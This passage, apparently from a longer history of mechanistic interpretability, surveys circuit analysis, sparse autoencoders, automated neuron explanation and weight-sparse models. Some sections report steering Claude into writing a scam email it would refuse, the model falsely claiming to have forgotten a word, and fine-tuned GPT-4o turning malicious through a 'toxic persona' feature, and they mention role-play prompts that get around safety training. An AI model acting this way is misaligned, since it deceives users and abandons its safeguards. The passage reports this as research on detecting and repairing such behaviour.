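The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 4 + 11 = 15 wraps around to 3. In step 3, the answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score only slightly less, at 0.87. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, so 3 still scores 1 but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Summing the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number.

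The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The researchers tested their account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. When they replaced its logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula did better than the network, so the parts of the logits it left out were mostly noise. When they edited the MLP's output to remove the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

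The account fitted individual neurons less closely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in their activations. The account was still the most complete explanation of a trained transformer at the time, comparable to the 1986 explanation of the symmetry network.

### What happened before the sudden improvement

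Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. They defined two "progress measures":

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memorized answers.

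The measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network therefore built the general algorithm gradually, during the long period when its test accuracy did not improve. Accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm on unseen questions.

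The researchers attributed both changes to weight decay, the slight shrinking of every weight that Hinton had used in 1986. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorizing the answers does, so weight decay favours it. Their experiments supported this explanation: networks trained without weight decay or a similar restraint never grokked, and those with weaker decay grokked later.

The researchers could not have used the progress measures to predict the jump, because they had to read the five frequencies off the finished network before they could calculate either measure. They acknowledged that they had no general way to tell when such a change would come.

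Modular addition became a standard test case. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still called modular addition a canonical problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that later researchers named the algorithm "Clock" and found that different training settings can produce other mechanisms.

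### Choosing the right name

The adding network had learned one artificial task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain something a real language model does with ordinary English. They worked mainly at Redwood and used an early version of TransformerLens.

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that is not repeated, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. For GPT-2 small the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

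To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only a chosen target, such as the final logits, and not the heads in between. This showed which heads influenced the answer directly. They then asked which earlier heads influenced those, and worked backwards. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven classes:

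| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy "John" to the position of the next word, "went" |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that copy to signal that the name is repeated and where it came before |
| Duplicate token | Send the same signal by attending directly from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | At the final "to", collect the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
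| Name mover | At "to", attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers are removed |

The researchers found separate evidence for each role. The three name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head.

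The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position has the larger effect. The model therefore does part of the task by passing along a word's location instead of the word itself, much as a computer program uses a pointer. Anthropic had described induction heads as continuing a repeated sequence, but in this circuit their output mainly marks a position.

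The last two classes in the table were surprises. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all the name movers and performance fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had compensated. A model may therefore be using a component even if removing it changes little.

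### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their explanation. They measured the average logit difference for the whole model and for the circuit alone. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The method resembled one in a forum post about modular addition that Nanda and Tom Lieberum had published earlier in 2022, months before their paper.

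1. **Faithfulness.** The circuit should perform as well as the model, so F(M) − F(C) should be close to zero. It was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
2. **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should also respond alike to damage. If the researchers remove any set of heads K from both, the two scores should stay close.
3. **Minimality.** Every head should be needed. For each one, there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing the head as well clearly changes the score.

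The circuit passed the third test, though for some heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference. It failed the second because the model was using something that the circuit left out. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's full score of 3.56.

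The first test was too easy to pass, because a circuit can match a model's score without containing everything the model uses. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, even though it was less complete.

The explanation also led to a correct prediction that if the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer except the first.

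Buck Shlegeris, one of the study's authors, called such work "streetlight interpretability" in the REMIX announcement because the researchers had chosen behaviours they expected to be easy to explain. In a first look at how GPT-2 small chooses between "is" and "was", Redwood had found a huge number of small effects, which Shlegeris guessed was more typical of language models. The name-finding task nevertheless became a common benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used it to study why GPT-2 small sometimes fails.

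### Automating the search and the checks

Finding a circuit by hand took a long series of patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC, developed with support from REMIX. ACDC treats the model as a network of connections between components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a sentence that does not involve the task, and permanently deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and it recovered all five types of component in their circuit. But the results depended heavily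 on the threshold and the choice of substitute sentences, and the algorithm tended to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues also had to score it against circuits found by hand, which were incomplete. Researchers still had to work out what each remaining component did.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, posted on the Alignment Forum in 2022, offered a stricter way to test a finished explanation of how a model works. If a component only detects whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, for example, its activation on a list starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on one starting with 8. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that an explanation permits, throughout the model, and measures how much of the performance survives. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, between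 72% and 88% survived, depending on how detailed the explanation was. The standard account of induction heads preserved only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. This rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to include more routes for information and to let the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one.

In a later comment on the post, a co-author described these as negative results and said they had led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months afterward. The method had also given mediocre results for the name-finding circuit. The commenter doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model, and thought one reason few researchers had adopted the test was that it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the account of modular addition had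 done quite well on the same kind of test.

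## Sparse autoencoders at scale, 2022 to 2024

By 2022, polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle to explaining the MLP layers of language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Anthropic had first tried to train models without superposition, as with SoLU. Its researchers even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but they still found polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues explained why with a simple example. A model has a single on-off neuron, and each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for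 an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours mixing two features in the neuron, because this lowers the loss.

The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and separate the features afterward. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had done something similar with photographs of natural scenes. They searched for a set of small patterns, called a dictionary, so that they could rebuild any patch of a photograph by adding up just a few of them. The patterns resembled the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. This approach became known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of a transformer.

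If superposition is real, a researcher has to infer thousands of feature activations from a few hundred neuron activations. This problem normally has infinitely many solutions, and it becomes solvable only if nearly all the features are zero at any moment. Even then, an exact solution can take impractically long to compute. A sparse autoencoder quickly approximates that solution. *Position* (2025) traces the method to Coates and Ng (2011) and Makhzani and Frey (2014), who trained such networks directly on images and obtained features such as edges.

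### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Let x be the activations of one layer of a language model for one token. A sparse autoencoder processes x in two steps, and training adds a third:

1. The encoder calculates an activation for every feature in the dictionary: f = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e).
2. The decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_d.
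3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features and is scaled by λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

For example, a layer with two neurons might have a dictionary of three features whose directions are 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, with no biases. For the input x = (−1, 1.73), the dot products are −1, 2 and −1. After ReLU, f = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × d₂ = (−1, 1.73), which equals x. Both neurons are active, but the autoencoder represents the input with only one feature.

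The penalty matters because f = (1, 3, 1) would reproduce the same input. Its activations add up to 5 instead of 2, so the penalty pushes training toward the explanation with one feature.

### Three groups in ten months

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then checked how closely each true feature matched its nearest counterpart in the dictionary the autoencoder learned.

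To the team's slight surprise, the simple autoencoder recovered almost all the true features over nearly a tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. Their results on a six-layer language model were unclear, since dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features. Sharkey later suspected that those autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The team also worried that the method might require more compute than training the language model.

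Sharkey then supervised a larger test, published as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They scored features with a method that OpenAI had published that year, in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict its activations. In the early layers, dictionary features scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions or directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last.

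The scores were modest in absolute terms. A perfect description would score 1, but descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The dictionaries also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the increase in uncertainty from having 25 equally likely next tokens to having 40.

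They used activation patching on the name-finding task as a causal test. They needed to patch fewer dictionary features than principal components to shift the model's predictions toward a different name by the same amount.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham's paper. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they examined one with 4,096 most closely.

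One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, yielded a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

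To find out whether such features were typical, co-author Adam Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Earlier ratings had relied on the strongest activations, which can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one meaning, so Jermyn judged 412 samples from across the whole range. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning Jermyn could not guess what they represented, and 12 for features, where the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A single rater from the research team is a weak basis for an exact figure, but the rating was blind and the gap was large. The features also scored better than the neurons in automated tests with the language model Claude.

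Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Neel Nanda, invited to comment on the paper, reproduced its main results on an open one-layer model and found that 92% of the features were spread over many neurons.

### Features that split

The larger dictionaries added new features and also divided existing ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three such features. The first responded mostly to letters in base64 and the second mostly to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

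Distinguishing letters from digits helped with prediction. The model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit is never followed by another digit, and the digit feature gave digits much less support as the next token.

Other splits were harder to justify. One dictionary had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics. Bricken and colleagues thought many of these were real, because different nouns follow "the" in different subjects. But they conceded that the sparsity penalty might be pushing the autoencoder toward features that are too specific, since activating one feature for "the in mathematics" is sparser than activating two, one for "the" and one for "mathematics". Sharkey thought the features were probably too fine-grained.

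If small dictionaries gave a coarse summary and large ones added detail, researchers could choose the level they needed. But feature splitting made it unclear whether a model has a definite number of features, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that looking for the correct number might not make sense.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

A one-layer transformer is far simpler than any model people use. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the Pythia study, was now on the team. They trained three dictionaries:

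| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features replacing the smallest dictionary's "San Francisco" feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% | 1 (the original) |
| 4 million | about 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | about 65% | 11 |

Features that were never active on a sample of ten million tokens counted as dead, which left the largest dictionary with only about 12 million working features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token.

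The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and for photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered this way.

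Other experiments tested more abstract features, including one that responded to many kinds of error in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning this feature up made the model output an error message for a correct program, while setting it to a negative value made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Turning up a feature for addition made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

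Templeton and colleagues also looked at intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the five features that mattered most to the answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps with this method.

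The team looked closely at features that might matter for safety, including ones for deception, flattery, security flaws in code, scam emails and biological weapons. Strengthening the scam feature made Claude write a fraudulent email it would normally refuse to write. The researchers also asked the model to forget a word. It normally claimed to have done so, although it cannot. When they strengthened a feature for internal conflict, it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

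These edits show that the features can influence behaviour in the expected direction. But most of the edits used activations several times higher than any the model produces by itself, so they reveal less about what the features do in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues also warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be "actually useful for safety".

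The dictionaries were incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. The reconstructions also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

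### Replacing the penalty

The standard method had two technical faults. The first was shrinkage. The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also reduces the activations of features that should be active. In an example from a reader of Conjecture's report, the correct activation is 2 and the penalty equals the activation f, so training minimizes (2 − f)² + f. The minimum is at f = 1.5, so the autoencoder learns an activation that is too low.

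The second fault was the growing share of dead features. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI addressed both faults in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule Makhzani and Frey had introduced, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, activations of (3.0, 0.4, 2.1, 0.2) become (3.0, 0, 2.1, 0). The remaining activations keep their full size, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. TopK also gave more accurate reconstructions than the standard method for the same number of active features, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

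OpenAI's 2024 paper "Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reported that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died without countermeasures. The researchers reduced this share by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and by adding a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. In their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations, only 7% were dead.

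Gao and colleagues also proposed a stricter way to measure lost information. Researchers had usually compared the damage from a reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, and the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. Gao's team instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. The estimate was 10% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so the autoencoder had discarded much of what made the model good despite its high score.

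Google DeepMind researchers published another variant, JumpReLU, in July 2024. It gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

TopK fixes the number of active features per token, however complicated the text is, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. JumpReLU's threshold removes weak activations, which had matched their features' descriptions least well in Anthropic's dictionaries, and leaves strong ones at full size. Its training penalizes the number of active features rather than their strength, so it also avoids shrinkage. Researchers continued to use TopK too, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used it to study reasoning models because it avoids shrinkage.

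### No ground truth

These improvements made reconstructions more accurate, but researchers wanted features that matched what the model computes. Conjecture could compare learned features with the true ones because it used artificial data, but nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Templeton and colleagues called their training objective only a proxy for interpretability, and said they did not know how to choose the right balance between accuracy and sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues had varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

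Gao and colleagues pointed out that an autoencoder can score better on reconstruction and sparsity while learning a worse dictionary. With enough features, it could assign a separate one to every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature at a time, but the features would explain nothing.

Features can also reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on its activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, and the others were hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that standard quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, so those scores are poor evidence that a feature reflects something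 the model learned. Experiments that remove or strengthen a feature provide better evidence, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how later layers use the activations.

Sharkey also noted that a dictionary lists features but does not show how features in one layer produce those in the next. Researchers later tried to trace these connections with transcoders.

### Why so many groups joined

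Sparse autoencoders spread quickly partly because small ones took little compute to train. Cunningham's team could train one in under an hour on a single graphics processor. The method needed no labelled data and worked on any model whose activations a researcher could record. A single training run produced thousands of features to examine. Earlier circuit studies had required months of work on one behaviour. Newcomers could also improve the method without first explaining a model, since reconstruction error and sparsity were easy to measure.

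The groups shared their work early. Conjecture posted its results before it understood the language model data, and other researchers soon reproduced the experiments on artificial data. Sharkey later guessed that the post had brought the research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Nanda released trained autoencoders and a tutorial alongside Anthropic's 2023 paper, and OpenAI released code and a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

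The method appealed to AI companies because it made a scientific obstacle look like an engineering problem. Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda might depend on scaling the method, and large AI laboratories were good at that kind of work. Some researchers also hoped to achieve "enumerative safety" by listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model would not behave dangerously.

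But scaling took a lot of compute. Bricken estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a single layer of 10,000 neurons. Few universities could train dictionaries for every layer of a capable model. Google DeepMind did so for its open Gemma 2 models and released the results as Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024. It contained more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders and covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, so outside researchers could study those models' features without training dictionaries themselves.

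## OpenAI's interpretability work after the 2021 departures

Some of OpenAI's interpretability researchers stayed when Olah and others left for Anthropic. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had worked on the curve detectors, were still at OpenAI in 2023, alongside newer colleagues such as Leo Gao, Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing. The rebuilt group produced the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 and worked on several problems largely unrelated to dictionaries. It first tried to automate the slowest part of the earlier work, which was describing neurons one at a time.

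### Neuron descriptions by GPT-4

Cammarata proposed giving this job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation for each token, and writes a short description.
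2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth score about 0.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 8, with the 8s on "Tuesday" and "Friday". Given the description "the word Tuesday", the simulation might predict 0, 8, 0 and 0, which scores 0.58. Given "days of the week", it might predict 0, 4, 0 and 4, which scores 1 because correlation measures the pattern of activations, not their overall size.

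OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 MLP neurons in the model. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata later put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its descriptions, but people still wrote better ones.

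A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern or that no short description exists, as with a highly polysemantic neuron. Even a high-scoring explanation describes only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on later layers. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted GPT-4's description of it and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron's activation affected how the model handled the concept described. Even for the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident, error rates were high and changing the activation had little or no effect.

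The scoring method proved more useful than the neuron descriptions. Cunningham's team adopted it for sparse autoencoders within months, and OpenAI later used GPT-5 to describe features in the same way, as in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI presented the neuron descriptions as a step toward automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In July 2023, two months after the paper, it assigned this goal to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both co-authors of the paper. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Interpretability was one of several methods the team pursued for controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

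Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike, who joined Anthropic, said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. The paper on the GPT-4 dictionary appeared the next month and listed both men as authors.

Interpretability research at OpenAI continued after it lost its two most senior sponsors. In December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht called the OpenAI team "departed but not forgotten" in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes. This was premature, as Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour, who were listed first and second on the dictionary paper, helped lead the main studies of 2025.

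Other researchers did leave. Wu and Mossing co-wrote a May 2026 Anthropic paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). In its method, one model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. This resembles the explain-and-simulate procedure of 2023, with the important difference that training improves the two models together.

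### A villain inside GPT-4o

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

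To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They then

1. ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions, and picked 1,000 features from those whose average activation had risen most;
2. added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether its answers became malicious;
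3. kept the ten features with the strongest effect, and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less malicious;
4. read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

In these steering experiments they limited the strength of each change so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

The most effective feature, number 10 in their ranking, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chat data, it was active on prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by having the model play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm.

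Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which a feature for satire did increase.

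Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. The steering results are consistent with this explanation. So is the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, which sometimes included the phrase "bad boy persona" after similar training.

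The feature might also give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation had risen substantially, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the test questions. Misalignment appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, although the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, which weakens this result. They described their case as relatively straightforward because they already knew what behaviour to look for and could compare the model with a version from just before a brief fine-tuning.

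Repairing the model did not require the feature at all. Further training on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, dropped the need for a second model to compare. For each feature i, they estimated how much less likely a bad answer would become if they replaced the feature's activation with its average:

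estimated effect = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the layer's activation, ā is its average over many prompts and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in a would alter the loss on the answer. The estimate is large when the feature is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers subtracted the corresponding estimate for a good answer to the same prompt, then tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering. More of these features changed the model's behaviour than the 100 whose activations had risen most.

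The researchers used the method to study misalignment and a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and strengthening it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The feature was most active on emotionally charged political argument, so "persona" may be too narrow a description of what drives emergent misalignment.

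A team in Germany has since extended the main finding to four models with public weights (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). The team produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering single features, and brought misaligned models back to near their normal rates. They also traced the features to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

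### Models with most of their weights removed

The features of a sparse autoencoder may reflect the autoencoder's own training as well as the model's computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training models simple enough to read directly. Anthropic had tried a similar approach with SoLU, but Gao and colleagues limited the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

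The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability for the right answer. They froze every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance collapsed.

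The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

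A more surprising test involved a circuit for closing lists, which need two brackets if they are nested inside another list and one if they are not. An attention head estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake a very long nested list for a simple one, and it did, which is good evidence for the explanation. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar shortcut.

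Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, taking about a day for each. Their explanation of how the model tracks a variable's type was only partial.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Gao and colleagues had not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they thought sparse models would probably never match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) called the project "a very ambitious bet".

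One possible way around the extra compute that sparse models need is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small "bridge" networks that translate between their activations. In an early test, Gao and colleagues edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second test, on when to end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

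Later researchers disagreed about how much the small circuits explain. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but gave evidence that the circuits do not match the model's actual computation. Wu, by then a mentor in Anthropic's fellowship program, helped supervise that work. Gao and colleagues had conceded that freezing activations at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) was more favourable, finding that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one by one, which was not true of a dense model.

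### Activation probes in internal monitoring

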